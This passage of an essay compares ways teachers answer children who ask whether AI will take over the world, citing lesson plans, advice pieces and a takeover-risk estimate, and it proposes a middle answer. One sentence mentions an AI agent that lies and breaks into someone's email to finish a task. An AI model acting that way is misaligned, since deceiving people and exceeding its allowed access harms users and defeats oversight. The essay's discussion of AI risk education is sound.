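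A robot under human control can still be dangerous. Shellenbarger also interviewed the mother of Gianna, a six-year-old who loved making a robot obey her commands. Her mother said Gianna had "plans to take over the world" with a robot's help.

The main risk with correction is false reassurance. Calling a robot "it" tells a child that the robot is not a person, but things that aren't people, such as floods, can still be dangerous. "Tool" describes a calculator well but is less apt for an AI agent that lies and breaks into somebody's email to finish a task. Answers to the question of what a computer can't do also go out of date. The Foundation's article accepts "paint a picture" as a true answer, on the grounds that AI art only uses things that people created. A child who has just made a picture of a dragon with an image generator may not be convinced. In a comment under the article, a reader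 objected that most people who tell jokes didn't invent them either. Someone replied that people tell jokes with understanding and intention, which AI systems lack. That may be so, but a machine that doesn't understand jokes can still do harm.

The second approach treats the danger as an open question. In Michaelsen's *Lesson Plan*, published online in 2025, pupils read a Guardian article about the risk of AI escaping human control. The article compares this risk with the one scientists calculated in 1945, that the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere. Pupils discuss whether anyone could calculate the "Compton constant", the physicist Max Tegmark's term for the probability that AI escapes human control. They compare how different sources present the risk, then write an essay with at least one counterargument. The plan gives no age, but the reading and essays would suit teenagers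 better than ten-year-olds.

This approach is more honest about what experts don't know, and it gives pupils practice in judging arguments they will meet anyway. Some of its questions are less open than others. For one essay, pupils consider whether the fear of AI escaping control is justified "or a barrier to innovation", although it could easily be both.

Critics could fairly say that Michaelsen's plan may upset pupils for no good purpose. A fifteen-year-old may write a good essay but also lose sleep over AI companies she can't regulate. The plan has no step for helping a pupil who becomes distressed. There is little evidence on how often this would happen. One of the two Swedish interview groups was more scared than the other, but their lessons had covered much more than existential risk, and nobody had measured the pupils' fear beforehand.

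Advice to parents and teachers in 2026 has often focused on how children should feel. In September, *Let's have open and intelligent conversations with our children about AI* (Bernard and McNall, 2026) urged schools and parents to help children feel at ease with the technology, and *What We Tell Our Kids About AI* (Karnal and Kreiter, 2026) warned that people who dwell on what might go wrong may stop noticing what is going right. Both concerns are reasonable, but an answer that puts a child at ease can still be wrong. *Why the tween years are a good time to talk* (PBS News, 2026) suggests asking how AI products are designed, why companies built them that way and how they make children feel, all of which an adult can discuss without predicting the future.

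### A ten-year-old asks

Suppose a ten-year-old boy puts up his hand and asks, "Will AI take over the world?" His brother has told him that it will.

A teacher who favours correction tells her class that AI is a computer program that makes predictions, as a phone does when it guesses the next word in a message. She says it isn't a person and doesn't want to be king. When she asks what computers can't do, a girl says they can't give you a hug. This helps a boy who had been picturing an army of robots. But if he goes home believing that AI will never take over, he is more certain than the experts are. When he later sees an AI researcher on the news warning about takeover, he may wonder what else his teacher told him just to calm him down.

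A teacher who prefers open discussion says that nobody knows whether AI will take over. Some people who build AI think it could, and others think that people and laws would stop it. She asks what AI would need to take over. The boy says that it would have to be cleverer than everyone and want to be in charge. Another pupil asks whether it could cause trouble without wanting to. Then the bell rings. At bedtime, the boy remembers that some of the people who build AI agree with his brother.

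A teacher talking with a ten-year-old would do well to correct his ideas about AI today, but she should not promise that AI will never take over. She could first ask what he imagines when he says "take over", since he may mean something she can rule out. She could tell him that AI does not run the world today and that the chatbot on his tablet is not secretly a person. Then she could say that experts disagree about much more powerful AI, that adults are working to keep it safe, and that it isn't his job to solve the problem.

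This answer is a judgement based on the weaknesses of the other two, and none of the studies described here has tested it. Researchers could test it by randomly assigning each class to hear one of the three answers. A week later, they could ask the children separately how smart they think AI is, whether they expect it to take over, and how much they worry about it.
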